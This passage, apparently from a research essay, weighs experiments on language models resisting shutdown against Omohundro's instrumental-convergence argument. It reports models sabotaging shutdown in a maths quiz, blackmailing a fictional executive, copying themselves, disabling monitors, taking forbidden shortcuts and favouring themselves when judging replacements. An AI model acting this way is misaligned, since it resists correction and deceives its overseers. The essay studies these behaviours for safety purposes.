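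Omohundro assumed that machines would become maximizers of expected utility. Thornley's first theorem reaches a similar conclusion without requiring the agent to assign numbers to outcomes or to compare every pair of them, which weakens the objection that real machines won't maximize anything. But a capable learner doesn't have to develop a drive to protect itself, since Q-learning doesn't learn to avoid interruptions, even though nobody designed it that way.

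The main thing the proofs add to Omohundro's argument is that an agent with an ordinary goal can also seek shutdown, if its designers make shutdown too attractive. In Omohundro's example, being off is worth nothing to the robot, so resistance is the only fault to worry about. A designer who knew only the 2008 argument might keep raising the reward for shutting down until the robot stopped resisting, and would have no reason to think a reward of 2,000 was worse than one of 1,000.

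## Tests in which language models could avoid shutdown

Researchers have given language models a task, some tools and an opportunity to avoid shutdown. Some models often avoid shutdown in these tests. That doesn't by itself confirm Omohundro's argument, because a model might resist for reasons unrelated to completing its task.

Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it would win fewer games if it were off. A model that resists for the same reason should do so when shutdown would stop it from finishing a task, but not when the task is already done or when something else will finish it just as well. A good test therefore needs at least two versions, one where shutdown would interfere with the task and one where it wouldn't.

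There are at least four other explanations for resistance. The model may have conflicting instructions and no clear way to rank them. Training that rewarded it for finishing tasks may have left it with a habit of getting round obstacles. It may be imitating the stories about computers like HAL in the text it learned from. Or it may value staying on for its own sake. These explanations predict partly different behavior:

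| Explanation | Shutdown would interrupt the task | The task is finished | People say clearly that shutdown comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | Resists | Complies | Depends on how it weighs the order against the task |
| Ambiguous instructions | Sometimes resists | Complies | Complies |
| Habit of finishing tasks | Resists | Complies | May still resist |
| Imitation of stories | Resists if the scene resembles a story | The same | The same |
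| Staying on as an end in itself | Resists | Resists | Depends on how it weighs the order against staying on |

A model that resists shutdown even after finishing its task may value staying on, or it may be imitating a familiar scene. If it complies once the task is done, its behavior is consistent with the chess robot's reasoning, but also with ambiguity or habit. Distinguishing these three explanations requires further comparisons.

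### A maths quiz with a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an independent research group, ran the best-known test, which Thorstad describes. They had thirteen leading models request and solve maths problems one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model prevented the shutdown and went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

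Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when they added that the models should comply even if this interfered with their task, and to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Accounts of Grok 4's resistance to shutdown differ. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that it rose from 93% to 97% under the strictest wording. The accounts may differ because Palisade tried its instructions both in the user's message and in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model.

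Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising. The researchers had told the models to complete a task and had given them no reason to treat shutdown as anything but an interruption. The robot in Omohundro's 2008 paper is in roughly the same position, because its designers told it to play chess and gave it no instructions about being switched off.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that unclear instructions explained Palisade's results. They built a similar test and ran it a thousand times on Gemini 2.5 Pro under each set of instructions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was the request that would shut it down, a stricter standard than Palisade's. With no advance instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of runs. When they told it beforehand to allow shutdown, it complied in 84%. When they also said that this took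 priority over the maths and explained how to comply, it complied every time.

As Thorstad reports, the clarified instructions eliminated resistance in all three models the DeepMind team tested. The models still complied when the team told them it would wipe them and install a more capable system.

The most useful comparison for the 2008 argument moved the shutdown instruction to after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini and both OpenAI models then complied every time. So they resisted only when shutdown got in the way of the task, as Omohundro's argument predicts. The result also suggests that these models don't value staying on for its own sake, or at least not strongly enough to act on it in a maths quiz.

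Ambiguity could produce the same pattern, and Gemini's written reasoning somewhat supports that explanation. In a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply at once, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. The share was 89% in the smaller number of runs where the researchers had warned Gemini about the notice and it still didn't comply at once. If Gemini took the notice for another puzzle, it may not have been treating the shutdown as real.

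Ambiguous instructions can contribute to resistance without ruling out instrumental reasoning. A model that interprets its instructions as putting the maths problems first still has to recognize that shutdown would prevent it from solving them, and act on that, in order to resist. This is the chess robot's reasoning applied to a goal that lasts a few minutes. The tests with clearer instructions show that these models give an explicit order enough weight to override the goal, like the chess robot that counted disobedience as a loss of 700 wins. If developers could always achieve this by adding a sentence, they would have a much easier job than the designers of a robot that cares only about chess. The DeepMind researchers did not claim that their sentence would work everywhere, and they thought resistance could easily return in a modified version of the test.

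Palisade's researchers considered ambiguous instructions and survival behavior as explanations but said that these "can't be the whole explanation", according to Live Science. ScienceAlert reports that they favored another explanation, a drive to complete the assigned task that persists even when people explicitly tell the model to allow shutdown. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's stricter wording in its own test and found that it worked less well than DeepMind's. This is consistent with a drive that weak instructions don't overcome, but it also shows how much the result depends on the exact phrasing.

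Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when they learned that they would never run again, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. This is harder to explain by the task alone. Any shutdown during the quiz prevents the model from finishing it, so permanence shouldn't matter to a model whose only goal is to finish the quiz. It might matter to a model that values staying on, or to one that has learned from fiction how computers respond to permanent shutdown. When DeepMind combined a similar threat with a clear order to comply, the threat made no difference.

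Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test in which a language model controlled a robot dog, using its camera feed and issuing movement commands. The model had to patrol a room with a big red button that shut the dog down. When the camera showed a person pressing the button, the model sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made this rarer but did not eliminate it.

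Unlike Stockfish, the robot dog has a task in the physical world, can see the person at the switch and can affect whether it stays on. The demonstration makes it harder to argue that resistance is possible only in a text-based quiz. The model's motive remains as uncertain as before, because the button threatened both the patrol and the model's continued operation.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

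According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in a more elaborate scenario, a simulated email system where each model had an ordinary business task. In one test, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down later that day and was having an affair. Several models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. VentureBeat reports blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading companies' models when they faced both a shutdown and a conflict between their goals and those of the company in the test.

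A more extreme version put the executive's life at risk. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the models would take actions that led to his death if they faced both replacement and a goal that conflicted with his agenda. The scenario resembles Omohundro's killer robot, except that Lynch and colleagues deliberately left out less harmful options. Their results show what some models do in such a position but don't measure how often a model would end up in one. Anthropic had not seen this behavior in real use.

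When a test combines a threat of replacement with a conflict of goals, it is hard to tell which one the model is responding to. Lynch and colleagues therefore also tried a version without the conflict, in which the model read in emails that its replacement had the same priorities and performed better. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail.

This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the 2008 argument. A chess robot whose goal counts its successor's wins would step aside for a better player if it was confident enough that the successor shared its goal. Some models did doubt this, writing that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement's priorities. Others reasoned that because they had served the company well, shutting them down must be bad for it. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. The stated reasons in this one experiment therefore fit at least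 two of the explanations, and they may not be the reasons that produced the models' behavior.

Claude was also much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real than when it treated it as a test. The test may therefore underestimate what the model would do in a real situation, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual. The difference could also arise because whatever leads the model to take the scenario seriously in some runs also makes it more likely to act dramatically.

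Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, gave OpenAI's o1 a goal and varied how strongly the instructions emphasized it. When o1 had a strong goal and found messages about its imminent replacement, it tried to copy itself and interfere with the replacement in about 2% of tests. In about 5%, it tried to disable the system monitoring it. Without the strong instructions, attempts to disable the monitoring fell below 1%. A stronger goal should produce more resistance if the model is reasoning instrumentally, but emphatic wording might also lead it to infer that any method is acceptable. Apollo described the tests as measuring o1's capabilities rather than its inclinations.

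### When the official route is blocked

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) came closest to testing Omohundro's 2008 mechanism directly. To find out whether models take a forbidden shortcut because it is useful, they varied its usefulness and kept as much else as possible the same. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the instructions did not mention.

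In one task, a model has to submit its analyses before the company retires the virtual machine (a simulated computer) it is working on. It can follow the official procedure, which includes asking for an extension, or take a shortcut by interfering with the shutdown controls. In another, the model has to save a training run that the company's cost controls are about to end. Other tasks are unrelated to shutdown and involve actions such as spending another team's budget without approval.

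The researchers ran every model three times on eight versions of each task, 1,680 runs in all. The models took a shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. The following table gives the effect of each change to the tasks, in percentage points:

| Change to the task | Effect on how often models took the shortcut |
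|---|---|
| Official route blocked | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Rule about the shortcut made vague | +4.8 |
| Task described as critical | 0.0 |
| Existential framing added to a critical task | −0.5 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6 |

Blocking the official route raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37. Models that took a shortcut had usually tried the official route first. In the budget task, for example, GLM-5.1 cut costs by the approved methods, was still 500 credits short, and took the missing credits from another team. GPT-5.5 reached the same point but reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

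The models' behavior depended on whether the shortcut helped with the task, as one would expect if they took it as a means to an end. Disobedience can't explain the difference between useful and useless shortcuts, since both were permitted, and neither can a habit of using whatever tools are available.

The result for critical tasks is consistent with the claim that the chess robot gives up more to avoid shutdown when it has more at stake. The official route remained open in the critical version, so the model could finish without the shortcut. Because the shortcut removed no risk, *p* in the earlier formula was zero, and *pW* was zero however large *W* was. To test whether stakes matter, the researchers would need a task that was both critical and blocked, and none of their eight versions was both.

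Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that models responded to usefulness in their tasks but did not pursue coherent plans against their users' interests. In these tasks, a machine or a training run that the job depends on faces shutdown, so the benchmark is better evidence about instrumental reasoning than about whether a model protects itself.

In a follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Two small changes each reduced this to four: reminding the models of the policy, and giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. The second change resembles Shulman's advice to make cooperation more attractive, since it gives the model something acceptable to do when it can't finish.

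### Judging a replacement

Another way to separate the explanations is to ask a model for advice about its own replacement. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models benchmark scores for a deployed system and a candidate to replace it. The candidate was better on average, usually by only a few points. Each model judged the same scores twice, once in the role of the deployed system and once as the candidate. If a model favored keeping the deployed system in the first role and installing the candidate in the second, its recommendation depended on which role it had been given.

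Most models reversed their verdicts this way in more than 40% of scenarios, and one version of Grok 4 did so in 78%. As the deployed system, they cited integration costs or operational risks the scenario hadn't mentioned, but as the candidate they dismissed the same costs. The reversals became rarer as the candidate's advantage grew. The researchers also asked models to judge as a neutral outsider. Their verdicts as the candidate generally matched those they gave as the outsider. In the models with the most reversals, the verdicts given as the deployed system often differed from the outsider's, so the bias came mainly from resistance to being replaced.

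Omohundro's argument doesn't explain this very well. If the model's goal is for the company's work to go well, a better system would serve that goal, so the model should recommend the upgrade. It would have an instrumental reason to refuse only if its goal were limited to its own work. The behavior looks more like valuing one's own position, or playing the part of an incumbent. These are hard to distinguish with this test, because it assigns the model a role and then measures how much the role affects its judgment.

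Two of the variations give some support to the role-playing explanation. In the first, models that reasoned at greater length showed less bias. One Qwen model had a rate of 77%, compared with 33% for its reasoning version. If instrumental reasoning caused the bias, we would expect more reasoning to strengthen it, although Migliarini and colleagues point out that a model that reasons for longer may also be better at recognizing a test. In the second, telling the non-reasoning Qwen version that it should accept replacement reduced its rate to 32%.

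A low reversal rate does not always indicate good judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed itself in only 3.5% of scenarios, but when the test used real models' published results, it agreed to let nearly any competitor replace it, including some with weaker results. A company that wanted sound advice about upgrades would not be much better off with a system that always recommends its own replacement.

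*The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users who asked them to delete another model. The chatbots' own survival wasn't at stake, so valuing it can't fully explain what they did. If they needed the other model for their task, they might have protected it as a means to that end. Otherwise, the behavior suggests that they have learned something about how to treat AI systems in general.

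### What models learn in training

Palisade's researchers suggested that resistance may come partly from reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems, which mainly rewards correct final answers and might teach a model to work around obstacles. Comparing the same model before and after such training would be one way to test this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made that comparison, but they measured specification gaming rather than shutdown avoidance.

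*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study in which Perez and colleagues gave models questionnaires. Models with more training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly, more often expressed a preference for avoiding shutdown. The study measured only the models' answers, not their actions, and the 2026 paper warns that a model's choice to keep running in such a test doesn't demonstrate a motive to preserve itself.

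Reward for finishing tasks is also partly connected to the 2008 argument, because it could produce a model that has the goal of finishing and calculates how to achieve it. It could instead produce a model that has only learned a routine for getting past error messages. A test could tell the two apart by offering an action that removes an obstacle but doesn't help finish the task, since only the routine would lead a model to take it. *Instrumental Choices* included useless shortcuts of this kind, and the models almost never took them.

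The idea that models imitate stories also has some experimental support. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a model on written answers that treat its continued operation as worth preserving, in one case because shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The model was then tested in 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events, where it argued for its own preservation. In one transcript that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preserving behavior, it argued clearly for staying on but did not refuse or deceive anyone. So a model can learn this behavior from text without working out for itself that staying on is useful.

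Training text can also reduce the behavior. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Anthropic trained Claude on examples of safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. More recent Claude models are at or near zero on the original test. Because the training combined stories with principles, the drop can't be attributed to the stories alone. A more direct test would be to train two models on the same text, but remove the stories about rebellious computers for one of them.

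Adding one sentence to the instructions can have an even larger effect. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model showed behavior such as shutdown avoidance in 82% of cases when the sentence encouraged it and in 3% when the sentence discouraged it. A fixed desire to survive would presumably be less sensitive to wording. The result makes sense if the model adopts whatever character or goal the text suggests, but an adopted goal can still give it an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown.

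Marklund and colleagues describe how a system could come to value staying on even if its owner wanted the opposite. Suppose the owner of a chess robot wants it to dock itself and switch off after every tournament. The robot might mistake docking, a means of switching off, for an end in itself. It might then assign a one-time reward of 10 to being off and a reward of 1 to each docking. More than ten dockings would earn it more than switching off, so it keeps leaving the dock and coming back.

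Shutdown would not interrupt any unfinished task for this robot, and it would resist most when its owner had most clearly wanted it off. Marklund and colleagues offer this as a possible mechanism and did not test it on language models. A test like DeepMind's version, where the shutdown comes after the quiz, might reveal it, but the models complied in that version.

### Thorstad's reasons for caution

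Thorstad doesn't dispute that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, or that some future models probably will unless people intervene. But he doubts the experiments show that models would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He gives four reasons, based mainly on Palisade's quiz.

Finishing the quiz would do no significant harm, so a model that ignores a shutdown notice to solve a few more problems might take the notice more seriously if people were in danger. The scenario with the executive weakens this point because the harm there was severe, but the scenario was fictional, and some of the models may have recognized that.

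Thorstad also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task. The robot dog and the office tasks have since widened the range of tests, though mostly with more artificial settings. The measured rates vary from over 90% in the quiz to about 5% in *Instrumental Choices*, so neither figure can be treated as the general rate at which models resist shutdown. The gap doesn't mean that models improved, because the two figures measure different behavior.

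His third reason is that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This is fair if the question is which models resist after being told not to. Before those instructions were added, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. The earlier figures are the relevant ones for Omohundro's 2008 argument, because he was describing a robot whose designers had taken no special precautions.

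Finally, Thorstad cites DeepMind's finding that resistance vanished once the instructions included either directions for complying or the reason for the shutdown. He concludes that people should make shutdown requests clear and explain them, especially where a catastrophe is possible. This is sensible advice, but whoever writes the instructions has to foresee the conflict. Palisade's first instructions did not resolve the conflict between the quiz and the shutdown, and an operator who needs to stop a machine in an emergency may discover a similar gap only when the machine keeps working.
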